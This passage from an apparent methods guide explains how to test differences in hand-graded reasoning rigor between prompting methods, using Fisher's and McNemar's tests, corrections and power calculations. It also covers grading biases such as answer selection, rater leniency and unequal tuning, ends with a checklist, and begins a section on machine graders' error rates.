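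| ScienceQA | 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| StrategyQA | 0.92 | 0.81 to 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| BoolQ | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The two intervals largely overlap on ScienceQA and StrategyQA, but on BoolQ they overlap only between 0.87 and 0.89. A small overlap like this doesn't rule out a significant difference, because one sample is unlikely to have come out unusually high while the other came out unusually low. Testing the difference directly is more informative than comparing intervals by eye.

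### Fisher's exact test

The right test depends on whether both methods answered the same questions, which the paper leaves unclear. If each method had its own random set of 50 questions, the samples are independent and Fisher's exact test applies.

On BoolQ, 12 of the 100 chains failed, two from SR-FoT and ten from ordinary prompting. If the methods were equally rigorous, the 12 failures would fall among the 100 chains at random, with six on average in each group. The probability that exactly *k* of them are SR-FoT chains is

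C(50, *k*) × C(50, 12 − *k*) / C(100, 12),

where C(50, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* chains from 50. This gives 0.0001 for no failures, 0.0018 for one and 0.0120 for two, for a total of 0.0139. An equally large gap in favor of ordinary prompting would also have counted as a difference, so the test doubles this to 0.028.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally rigorous. It is not the probability that they *are* equally rigorous. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

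The table also gives an interval for the gap and, in the last column, a Bayesian estimate of the kind that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparisons. The interval uses Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. The Bayesian estimate starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each method.

| Dataset | Fisher's p-value | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Probability that SR-FoT is more rigorous |
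| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | 0.62 | 6 (−10 to 22) | 76% |
| StrategyQA | 0.74 | 4 (−9 to 17) | 74% |
| BoolQ | 0.028 | 16 (3 to 29) | 99% |

Two equally rigorous methods would often produce the first two results. The BoolQ result is better evidence, but changing one rating could raise its p-value above 0.05. The p-value would have been 0.07 if one more SR-FoT chain had failed, or 0.051 if one more ordinary chain had passed. Fisher's test is also conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so its true false-positive rate is usually below the nominal 5%.

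### Correcting for three tests

Testing on more datasets makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. With three independent tests of equally rigorous methods, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 can be as high as 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that with 100 such tests it is 99.4%. They therefore warn that counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05 is not a valid way to show that one method is better.

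Wan and colleagues base their conclusion on SR-FoT having the higher rigor rate on all three datasets. If the methods were equally rigorous, SR-FoT would still lead on all three about one time in eight, or slightly less often because of ties.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version, which is less severe, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. Both keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%. For BoolQ, which has the smallest of the three p-values, both give 3 × 0.028, or about 0.08, which is no longer significant. The other two corrected values are 1.

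A one-sided test, which counts only gaps in SR-FoT's favor, would halve the BoolQ p-value and bring the corrected figure down to 0.042. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* because they only want to know whether a faster or smaller version of a model has lost accuracy. Researchers can legitimately choose a one-sided test before seeing the results, but Wan and colleagues describe no such plan. A reader would also want to know whether the new method made reasoning worse.

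Researchers can also defend the number of tests they correct for more easily if they settle it early. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports Holm corrections both for the 28 comparisons that researchers fixed in writing before running the main set of questions and for all 40 tests they eventually ran.

### McNemar's test for the same questions

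If both methods answered the same 50 questions, the two sets of verdicts are not independent, because a question that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the variation due to difficulty. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts on the same documents, calls a test for independent samples invalid and less powerful on such data.

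McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions on which the two verdicts differ. If both chains pass or both fail, the question says nothing about which method is better. If the methods are equally rigorous, each differing question is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Suppose that only the first method fails on *b* questions and only the second fails on *c*, with *b* smaller than *c*. The exact p-value is then twice the probability of *b* or fewer heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

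2 × (C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *b*)) / 2<sup>*b* + *c*</sup>.

The published BoolQ totals don't reveal *b* and *c*, but they leave only three possibilities, since SR-FoT failed just twice.

| Questions both methods failed | Only SR-FoT failed | Only ordinary failed | Exact p-value | Corrected for three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.12 |
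| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

In the first row, for example, the calculation is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096. All three p-values are below 0.05 before correction, but only the last remains below 0.05 afterward. The BoolQ result therefore remains significant after correction only if both questions that SR-FoT failed were among the ten that ordinary prompting failed.

On the other datasets, the difference could not be significant, however the two methods' failures overlap. Even if every differing verdict goes in the same direction, at least six must differ for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05. On ScienceQA, the most favorable case for SR-FoT is that ordinary prompting failed the same nine questions as SR-FoT, plus three more, which gives a p-value of 2/2³, or 0.25. On StrategyQA, the most favorable case is two differing verdicts, which gives a p-value of 0.5.

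The exact test is also conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that its false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7% in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, although the nominal rate was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, though this isn't guaranteed in general. In one of their examples, which is close in size to the BoolQ comparison, 21 children were tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed a sign of lung complications and one lost it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039.

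For BoolQ, the mid-p values are 0.022, 0.012 and 0.004, in the order of the table. After correction for three tests they are 0.067, 0.035 and 0.012, so the middle case would also be significant. A team should choose between the two versions of the test in advance, since choosing afterwards could change whether a difference counts as significant.

These calculations would be unnecessary if the paper gave the verdicts for each question. Adding just the number of questions in each dataset on which both methods failed would let readers run McNemar's test. The full list of verdicts would be better because readers could also look for patterns among the failures. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) released the raw scores of 19 models on every test item, so anyone can recompute the figures. Releasing 300 rigor verdicts in the same way would take only a small spreadsheet.

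### How many chains are enough

Before anyone starts grading, researchers can estimate how many chains they need to detect a gap that would matter. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. The usual target is 80%. For two independent samples with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of chains per method is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

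The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula is a special case of one Miller gives for evaluations in general. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.80 and 0.88 takes about 330 chains per method, and detecting one between 0.76 and 0.82, the rates observed on ScienceQA, takes about 720. Fisher's test requires slightly more, about 350 and 750, because it is conservative. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

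With 50 chains per method, the power to detect a difference is at most about 19% for the first gap and 11% for the second. If one method's true rate is 0.80, the other's must be about 0.97 for 50 chains each to give 80% power. So the non-significant results on ScienceQA and StrategyQA were likely even if SR-FoT is somewhat more rigorous.

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. When ordinary prompting passes 40 of 50 chains, SR-FoT has to pass at least 48 for Fisher's p-value to fall below 0.05. The smallest significant gap in its favor is therefore 16 points, which is the gap observed on BoolQ. If the true gap were 8 points, a study of this size could find it significant only by overstating it, usually by about a factor of two. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn about such exaggeration in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and conclude that the most typical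 design for human rating studies is too small to detect small differences between models. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that the median human evaluation covered 100 generated texts.

The obstacle is rating time. If two people read each chain and each needs five minutes, the 660 chains for the 8-point gap take 110 hours, and the 1,440 chains for the 6-point gap take 240 hours. Competition proofs took the *Hard2Verify* annotators 90 minutes each, so a single reading of 660 proofs would take 990 hours. Few teams will spend that much time on what is usually a secondary result.

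Using the same questions for both methods can reduce the work considerably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired study can detect with 80% power:

2.8 × √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the share of questions on which the verdicts differ and *n* is the number of questions. In its example, two ways of choosing video frames gave different results on 35 of 200 questions, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of questions needed.

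| Share of questions with different verdicts | Questions to detect 0.80 against 0.88 | Questions to detect 0.76 against 0.82 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | About 150 | About 260 |
| 18% | About 220 | About 390 |
| As many as for unrelated verdicts (27% and 33%) | About 330 | About 730 |

Raters still read two chains per question. If the two verdicts differ on 12% of questions, the 8-point comparison takes 300 chains and 50 hours instead of 110. If they differ on 18%, it takes about 73 hours. If the BoolQ chains were paired, their verdicts differed on 16% to 24% of questions, so the 18% estimate is more realistic for methods like these.

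Pairing can reduce the number of questions needed even further when two systems are nearly identical. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared models with their compressed copies and found that pairing reduced the number by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. A model and its compressed copy usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Two prompting methods produce quite different chains, so the reduction is likely to be smaller.

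### Several chains for one question

Running the model several times on each question also produces more chains. Repeated runs can differ. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. A single chain is therefore weak evidence about how a method handles a particular question.

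But extra chains for old questions improve the precision of the overall rate less than chains for new questions do. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error). A second answer to each existing question cuts the variance by only a third, and further answers can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. If every chain takes the same time to grade, raters' time is better spent on new questions.

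If researchers grade several chains per question, they should not treat them as independent. The usual adjustment is to divide the total number of chains by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which gives the number of independent chains that would be equally informative. Here *m* is the number of chains per question, and *ρ* measures how alike the results are for chains on the same question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

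The same adjustment applies to questions made from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on grade-school mathematics problems and estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for variants of a template. The standard deviation of accuracy between draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for ten variants each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals had nearly the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

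If five chains for the same question were as alike as those variants, 50 chains from ten questions would provide about as much information as 13 independent chains. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by averaging the verdicts for each question and treating the question as the unit of analysis. For template variants, the unit is the template.

### Pooling the datasets

Fisher's test on the pooled totals from all three datasets, 135 passes out of 150 for one method and 122 out of 150 for the other, gives a p-value of 0.047, so a team that reported only the pooled result could call it significant. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the methods within each dataset and then combines the results, also gives 0.047. Changing one verdict could raise the pooled p-value to about 0.07.

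Pooling the datasets requires only one test and uses the small leads on ScienceQA and StrategyQA. It is also fairer here than in many studies because each method has the same number of chains from each dataset. With unequal numbers, a method could get a higher pooled rate just by having more chains from the easiest dataset.

However, the pooled rate is hard to interpret because it describes an equal mixture of science questions, yes-or-no trivia and reading comprehension, which no user is likely to need. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different subtasks should be analyzed separately because they don't come from the same distribution. Most of the pooled gap also comes from BoolQ. Without it, the totals are 87 and 82 out of 100, and the p-value is 0.43. A pooled test is most convincing when the researchers planned it in advance and report the separate results beside it.

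### What a non-significant result leaves open

The ScienceQA data are compatible with SR-FoT being 10 points worse or 22 points better, and either difference would matter to someone choosing a method. The p-value of 0.62 therefore does not show that the two methods are equally rigorous.

To show that two methods are about equally rigorous, researchers have to state in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 5 points, and then show that the true gap is probably within that margin. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. The methods count as equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

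Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy but differ on many questions. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics questions and found accuracies of 74.3% and 73.7%. From the first version to the second, 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 percentage points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions. That is too few, because equivalence requires two tests to succeed, and the formula gives each test an 80% chance of success but only about a 60% chance that both succeed. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,800 questions.

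A comparison of rigor ratings could use a wider margin, such as 5 percentage points. If the two methods are equally rigorous but their verdicts differ on 18% of questions, showing that their rigor rates are within that margin takes about 620 questions, or 1,240 chains.

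## How prompting methods can differ in rigor rate without differing in rigor

Even when a significance test rules out chance as the cause of a gap between two rigor rates, the method with the higher rate may not reason better. Its graded chains may have come from easier questions, its layout may have made raters more lenient, or it may have had more help. Several published comparisons have these problems, and readers can often detect them from the description of the methods.

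### Grading only right or only wrong answers

Suppose two prompting methods, A and B, are tested on 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. With both methods, 95% of chains that reach the right answer are rigorous on easy questions, and 70% are on hard ones. Chains with wrong answers are never rigorous. The methods solve the same number of easy questions, but B solves four times as many hard ones as A.

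| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, easy questions | 57 | 57 |
| Right answers, hard questions | 8 | 32 |
| Rigorous chains, easy questions | 57 × 0.95 = 54.2 | 57 × 0.95 = 54.2 |
| Rigorous chains, hard questions | 8 × 0.70 = 5.6 | 32 × 0.70 = 22.4 |
| Rigor rate among right answers | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Rigorous chains for all 100 questions | About 60 | About 77 |

Raters who see only chains with right answers will find method A more rigorous, although its reasoning is no better than method B's on easy or hard questions and it produces 17 fewer sound solutions. Method B's rate is lower because hard questions make up 36% of its right answers, compared with 12% of method A's.

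Readers should suspect this effect whenever a team graded only right answers and the two accuracies differ by more than a few points. The best remedy is to sample from all outputs. If raters have time only for right answers, the team can multiply each method's rate by its accuracy, which gives the totals in the last row. Comparing the methods only on questions that both answered correctly also equalizes the mix of questions, but ignores the hard questions that only method B solved.

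Selection can also work against a new method. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ARGOS on logic problems that leave out some common-sense facts. A language model proposes the missing facts, and a logic solver, a program that derives conclusions mechanically, tries to settle the question. If the solver can't, the model writes five chains and takes a vote. If the vote is too close, the system adds another fact and tries again.

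The team tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on true-or-false questions from the FOLIO dataset. They judged the reasoning sound in 85% of the right answers from ARGOS and 72% of those from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. ARGOS was also more accurate, at 81% to 68%, so its right answers probably included more of the hard questions. Multiplying each rate by the method's accuracy gives estimates of 69% and 49% for the share of all outputs that were both right and soundly reasoned, which widens the gap from 13 points to 20.

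Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, examined only wrong answers. Their prompt tells the model to devise a plan and carry it out. A longer version, PS+, also tells it to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results. They tested each prompt on GPT-3 with 100 word problems from GSM8K and assigned every wrong answer to one type of error.

| Error behind the wrong answer | "Let's think step by step" | Plan-and-Solve | PS+ |
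| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 46 | 43 | 39 |

The table counts a missing step only if the answer is wrong, so the counts would also fall if a prompt made the model guess better without reasoning better. The drop therefore doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the detailed instructions lead to high-quality reasoning steps. It is also too small to be statistically significant. Even if PS+ had fixed five of these failures and caused no new ones, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

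### Differences of form

A short chain contains fewer claims for a rater to fault. Suppose the question is whether a solid bronze ball sinks in water. With one prompt, the model writes that bronze is denser than water, so the ball sinks. When told to give a reason for every fact, it writes that bronze is an alloy of copper and zinc, that both metals are denser than water, and that bronze must therefore be denser too. Bronze is mainly copper and tin, so a rater would fail the longer chain. The model might have made the same mistake under the first prompt if it had stated what bronze is made of.

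The all-steps rule therefore penalizes the longer chain, while a score based on the share of correct steps rewards adding safe but useless steps. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) reports that standard machine graders often give good scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary. Human raters who pass every true statement would do the same.

Plans and restatements cause further trouble, as two outputs that Wang, Xu and colleagues print as examples of PS+ show. In one, a cafeteria has ordered 42 red apples and 7 green ones, but only 9 students want fruit. The model plans to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, then does the reverse and correctly gets 49 − 9 = 40. In the other, a recipe needs 8 cups of flour and Mary has already added 2. The model first writes that Mary needs to add 8 cups, then calculates 8 − 2 = 6.

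Both chains would fail if the rater graded everything but pass if the rater graded only the calculations. "Let's think step by step" doesn't ask for a plan or a list of the given facts, so the model has fewer chances to make these mistakes. If the rubric doesn't cover plans and restatements, the comparison depends partly on each rater's habits.

Counting steps can also mislead. The ordinary chain about rhyming words has six steps and the SR-FoT chain has five stages, but each contains only about three claims that could be wrong. The rest consists of restatements, plans and a question.

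The remedy is to have someone who doesn't know which method produced each chain mark the claims and inferences before the raters start. The raters then judge only these, and the team reports the average number per chain beside each rigor rate. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a language model similarly divided 50 chains into about 1,250 steps before two experts rated them without knowing which method had produced each chain. The experts judged only whether steps were useful, but the same preparation would work for soundness. Lei and colleagues had annotators label paraphrases separately from explicit reasoning, so a restatement could not count as an inference.

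Marking the claims does not solve the problem of the terse chain, because no one can mark a reason that the model didn't write. The rubric has to state which claims need a reason. If the answer to the bronze question depends on density, either both chains need to explain why or neither does.

### Unequal leniency

Raters may also miss more errors in one method's chains than in the other's. Suppose both methods have a true rigor rate of 0.80, and raters pass 95% of the rigorous chains from each. They wrongly pass 30% of method A's unsound chains and 50% of method B's. The observed rates are then

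A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

B: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86.

A familiar layout could change a prompting method's rigor rate without changing its rigor. Under the headings "Major premise", "Minor premise" and "Conclusion", even a bad argument looks like a logic textbook example, and a hurried rater may assume that the conclusion follows. Park and colleagues found that readers reported fewer errors in chains with a confident tone, so presentation can affect verdicts. But they did not vary the layout, and clearly labelled premises might instead make errors easier to find.

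Layout can also unblind raters, even after software has removed the headings. Wang, Xu and colleagues found a plan in 90 of 100 outputs from their basic prompt, and a rater would recognise most of these without any labels. *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model translates the problem into symbols and reasons with logical rules, so a rater could easily tell its output from an ordinary chain.

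Over the three datasets, raters passed 90.0% of SR-FoT chains and 81.3% of ordinary ones. Leniency alone could explain this whole gap only if raters were much more lenient with SR-FoT chains. For example, if 80% of the chains from each method were truly rigorous and raters passed 95% of those, they would have had to pass 70% of the non-rigorous SR-FoT chains but only 27% of the non-rigorous ordinary ones. A smaller difference in leniency could still account for part of the gap.

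To measure the effect of layout directly, researchers can take, say, 20 sound arguments and 20 with known faults, write each in both layouts, and show each rater only one version of any argument. Since the reasoning is the same, any consistent difference in pass rates comes from the layout. Researchers still need to plant errors in real chains, because the rewritten arguments may be tidier than the model's own.

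Authors who rate their own method may also grade it more leniently than the methods they compare it with. Readers have reason to suspect this when a paper describes the grading only as "manual" or reports that "we" checked the chains. Cotnareanu and colleagues appear to have done their own grading and mention no blinding.

People also overlook errors in their own work when they have no rival method to beat. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found logical errors in the published worked examples for at least three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tests for language models. One example contained the equation (−61) × (−3) = 123, in which the first number should have been −41. The people who wrote the examples confirmed all three errors.

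*RECAP* (2026), which compares ways of training models to reason about images, describes a better procedure. Each annotator saw three anonymous chains for the same question in random order, with the reference answer hidden. But two of the paper's authors helped set the reference rankings that annotators had to match before they could start, so the authors' preferences may still have influenced the results. Annotators also ranked the three chains for coherence, and a ranking can show which chain is best but not whether any of them is sound.

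### A definition that fits one method

A rubric can favor a prompting method if its criteria describe that method's format. Wan and colleagues regard the syllogism as more rigorous than an ordinary chain of thought. If their raters shared this view, they could fail an ordinary chain just because it wasn't a syllogism.

For example, a model might write that an octopus is a mollusk and therefore has no backbone. This leaves out the general rule that no mollusk has a backbone, which most readers would supply. SR-FoT uses its second prompt to elicit a general rule, so its chains rarely have this gap. A rater can't tell from the phrase "logically progressive" whether the gap matters.

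The check of ARGOS used two pass rules. When the logic solver had settled the question, the reasoning passed if none of the added facts was wrong. The solver's inferences didn't need checking because a solver does not make invalid ones, and the team reports that every solver-based answer passed. When the vote had settled the question, the team read one of the written chains. The 85% is therefore an average over both solver derivations and written chains.

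Suppose the solver had produced 46% of the right answers. The written chains would then need to pass only 72% of the time, the same rate as ordinary prompting, to give an overall rate of 85%. The team does not report the solver's share. The higher rate may be a real advantage of the whole system, but it can't show that the added facts led the model to write more logical chains, one of the explanations Cotnareanu and colleagues suggest.

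Readers should look for criteria that name a part of the new method and for pass rules that differ between methods. The simplest remedy is to adopt a rubric from an unrelated study. If none fits, someone who has seen neither method's output can write one. When a system includes a formal solver, researchers should report its answers separately.

### Choosing among several chains

With majority voting, researchers need a rule for choosing which of a question's chains to grade. Suppose a model writes ten chains for a question, seven of which reach the winning answer, and only five of those seven are rigorous. None of the other three chains is rigorous. A chain drawn at random from all ten has a 50% chance of being rigorous, and one drawn from the winning seven has a 71% chance. A researcher who searches the chains for a rigorous example will always find one.

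An ordinary method that writes one chain per question with the same reliability has a rate of 50%. The voting method could therefore appear more rigorous even though the model's chains are no better. Its rate of 71% may still be the right one to report if the system shows its users a random chain from the winning group, but then the ordinary method should also have ten chains and a vote.

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Filtered Reasoning Score* how much the choice can matter. They had nine small open models write 16 chains for each problem in six datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a chain by the average probability of the chain's least likely tokens (the words and parts of words that a model writes). GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then marked a sample of the chains from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. The reasoning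 score is the average of the four marks, rescaled to 0–100. The Filtered Reasoning Score averages this score over the chains each model was most confident in, normally the top 10%.

The table gives results for three of the models, averaged over the six datasets. The two DeepSeek models are small and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Most confident 50% of chains | Most confident 10% of chains |
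| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 |

Phi-4-Reasoning leads the smallest model by 9 points in one column and trails it by 10 in the other, and the columns differ only in which chains were selected. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident chains often had right answers, but much of their reasoning was poor.

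Pathak and colleagues also report larger changes in rank. Qwen2.5-7B falls from first of the nine models by accuracy to seventh by the filtered score, and the smallest DeepSeek model rises from eighth to second. These changes are weaker evidence about how the choice of chains affects rank, because they also reflect the switch from grading answers to grading reasoning.

The filter also changes the mix of questions. Pathak and colleagues rank the chains for all of a dataset's problems together, so some problems contribute several chains to the top 10% and others contribute none. They found that the top 10% did not come mostly from easy problems. Of the selected chains, 22.3% came from problems that the model solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts, and 16.4% came from problems it solved every time. Two models' filtered scores may still be based on largely different questions.

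The study compares models, but a prompting method that returns its most confident chain would raise the same issue. GPT-4o-mini's marks were also only a rough substitute for human ones. 78% of them were within one point of the human mark, but being within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

A team rating rigor should grade the chain that a user would see and fix the rule for choosing it before reading any chains. Cotnareanu and colleagues write only that they checked "one of the chains" from the final vote. If they looked for one that supported the winning answer, that gave ARGOS an advantage over the single ordinary chain.

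### Unequal tuning and help

Researchers who invent a prompting method usually try several wordings of their own prompt but only one of the prompt they compare it with. The appendix to *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* reports this in unusual detail. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, six wordings of the new prompt scored 70.6%, 72.6%, 84.0%, 94.2%, 99.0% and 99.6%. "Let's think step by step", which the team did not vary, scored 96.8%.

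The main results include only the 99.6% score, so the new method appears to beat the old one, although four of its six wordings did worse. On StrategyQA, two of the three wordings scored below the baseline. The best scores in the appendix match those in the main results, which suggests that the team chose its wordings using the same questions it then used for the comparison.

Choosing prompts by rigor rate would make this problem worse because the samples are small. Suppose a team rates 50 chains for each of six prompts, all with a true rigor rate of 80%. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 87% on average, just by luck. A team should therefore tune prompts on one set of questions, compare methods on another, and try as many wordings for the baseline as for the new method.

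Wan and colleagues gave each method the same number of worked examples and used the same sampling settings for the methods that write a single chain. But the ordinary chain they print gives its answer, "job", before its reasons. A model writes in order, so those reasons could not have helped it find the answer. SR-FoT's final stage also begins with the answer, but the model had already written both premises by then.

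If ordinary chains often gave the answer before the steps, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. A chain that argues for a wrong answer must also contain a fault. Asking for the steps first would have been an easy fix.

A fairer baseline for SR-FoT would also get five model calls, and could use the extra four to check and revise an ordinary chain. ARGOS generates 18.4 chains per question on average. For the accuracy results, Cotnareanu and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over a similar number of ordinary chains, 20. In the hand-graded check, they compared ARGOS only with a single chain, but concluded that its reasoning is sounder than that of majority voting as well. ARGOS also received each problem in both words and logical notation.

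In some studies, people help the model under only one of the methods. *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025) tested four chatbots on six essay questions about Taiwanese family and inheritance law. In the baseline, the model answered each question in one go. In the guided method, it answered a series of shorter questions, and a person confirmed or corrected each answer before the next question. The model then wrote its essay from the checked answers.

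A law professor and a law student graded the essays from 0 to 10 without knowing which model or method had produced them. The guided essays scored higher on average for all four models. Blinding the raters was good practice, but it could not remove the effect of the corrections. For example, one question involves a divorce agreement with forged witness signatures. Without guidance, Gemini treated the divorce as valid and reasoned coherently from this false premise to a wrong conclusion. Correcting that premise alone could repair the whole essay.

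A third condition, with the same short questions but no corrections, would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the human help. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because parts of the results give scores for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which are not among the four models the study lists.

### Accuracy gains from invalid reasoning

Even with equal help, higher accuracy does not show that a prompt works by making the model more logical. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Each prompt contained three worked examples, and in one version the team made the reasoning invalid but kept the right answers. One example stated that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

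On average, Codex's accuracy was almost the same with examples of invalid reasoning as with valid ones, and higher than with examples that had no reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote the invalid examples once and did not tune them, so the comparison did not favor them. They scored only the answers, so their results don't show whether Codex's own chains were sound.

Wang, Min and colleagues had read the chains in a similar experiment with InstructGPT (*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2022). The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems.

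| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning about unrelated matters | 11.0% |

Invalid examples produced 73% of the gain that valid ones did. When the model had seen only invalid examples and answered correctly, its own reasoning was almost always sound. The team concludes that examples mainly show the model what kind of text to write and that it had already learned how to reason during training.

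A gain in accuracy or rigor from SR-FoT could likewise come from dividing the task into stages rather than from the syllogism. To test this, researchers could keep the five stages but ask for useful facts instead of premises. If the rigor rate stayed the same, the gain in rigor would not be due to the syllogism.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

All four hand-graded comparisons of prompting methods discussed here treated the methods unequally in at least one serious way. Only the legal study reports blinding its raters, but it also gave one method the most help.

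| Comparison | Outputs graded | Raters | Main inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan and colleagues | 50 per method and dataset; unclear whether wrong answers were eligible | Not described | Five model calls against one |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Wrong answers to 100 problems | Not described | Several wordings against one |
| Yu and colleagues | Essays on six questions | Professor and student, blinded | Human corrections for one method |
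| Cotnareanu and colleagues | Right answers only; number not given | Apparently the authors | About 18 chains against one |

A team planning a comparison can avoid these problems by following the steps below, which readers can also use to judge published comparisons.

1. Tune both prompts on separate questions, with the same number of trial wordings for each, and then fix them.
2. Give both methods the same information, number of model calls and human help. If this is impossible, report the difference.
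3. Draw one random set of questions and grade both methods' outputs on all of them, whether the answers are right or wrong.
4. If a method writes several chains, choose the one to grade by a rule set in advance, and apply the rule to both methods.
5. Use a rubric that does not refer to either method's format, with the same pass rule for both. State how to treat questions, plans, restatements and missing reasons.
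6. Have someone who does not know the methods mark the claims and inferences, and report the average number per chain.
7. Recruit raters from outside the team, remove labels that identify the method, and hide the reference answer. Afterwards, ask the raters to guess which method produced each chain.
8. Plant the same kinds of error in both methods' chains and report the false pass rate for each.
9. To credit a particular feature of a prompt, also test a version that lacks only that feature.
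10. Publish both verdicts for every question, with the chains and final answers.

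## What machine graders and formal proofs can take over

Detecting an 8-point gap between two rigor rates can take raters more than 100 hours, so many teams have a machine grader judge the steps instead. The grader may be a language model with written instructions or a smaller model trained to score steps. It can grade thousands of chains overnight, but researchers can rely on its rigor rate only if they know how often its judgments differ from those of careful human raters.

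### Two error rates

To check a machine grader, researchers run it on chains that people have already graded. They calculate the share of sound steps it accepts and the share of faulty steps it catches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A grader that accepts everything accepts 100% of the sound steps and catches 0% of the faulty ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

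Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human ones, can hide this failure when most steps are sound. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders on the competition proofs in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps and caught 78.7% of the faulty ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, accepted 98.4% and caught 10.1%. Suppose both had the same error rates on an easier set in which 95% of steps are sound. Their plain accuracies would be

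GPT-5: 0.95 × 0.944 + 0.05 × 0.787 = 93.6%

Llama: 0.95 × 0.984 + 0.05 × 0.101 = 94.0%.

Llama would look slightly better, although it misses nine faulty steps in ten.

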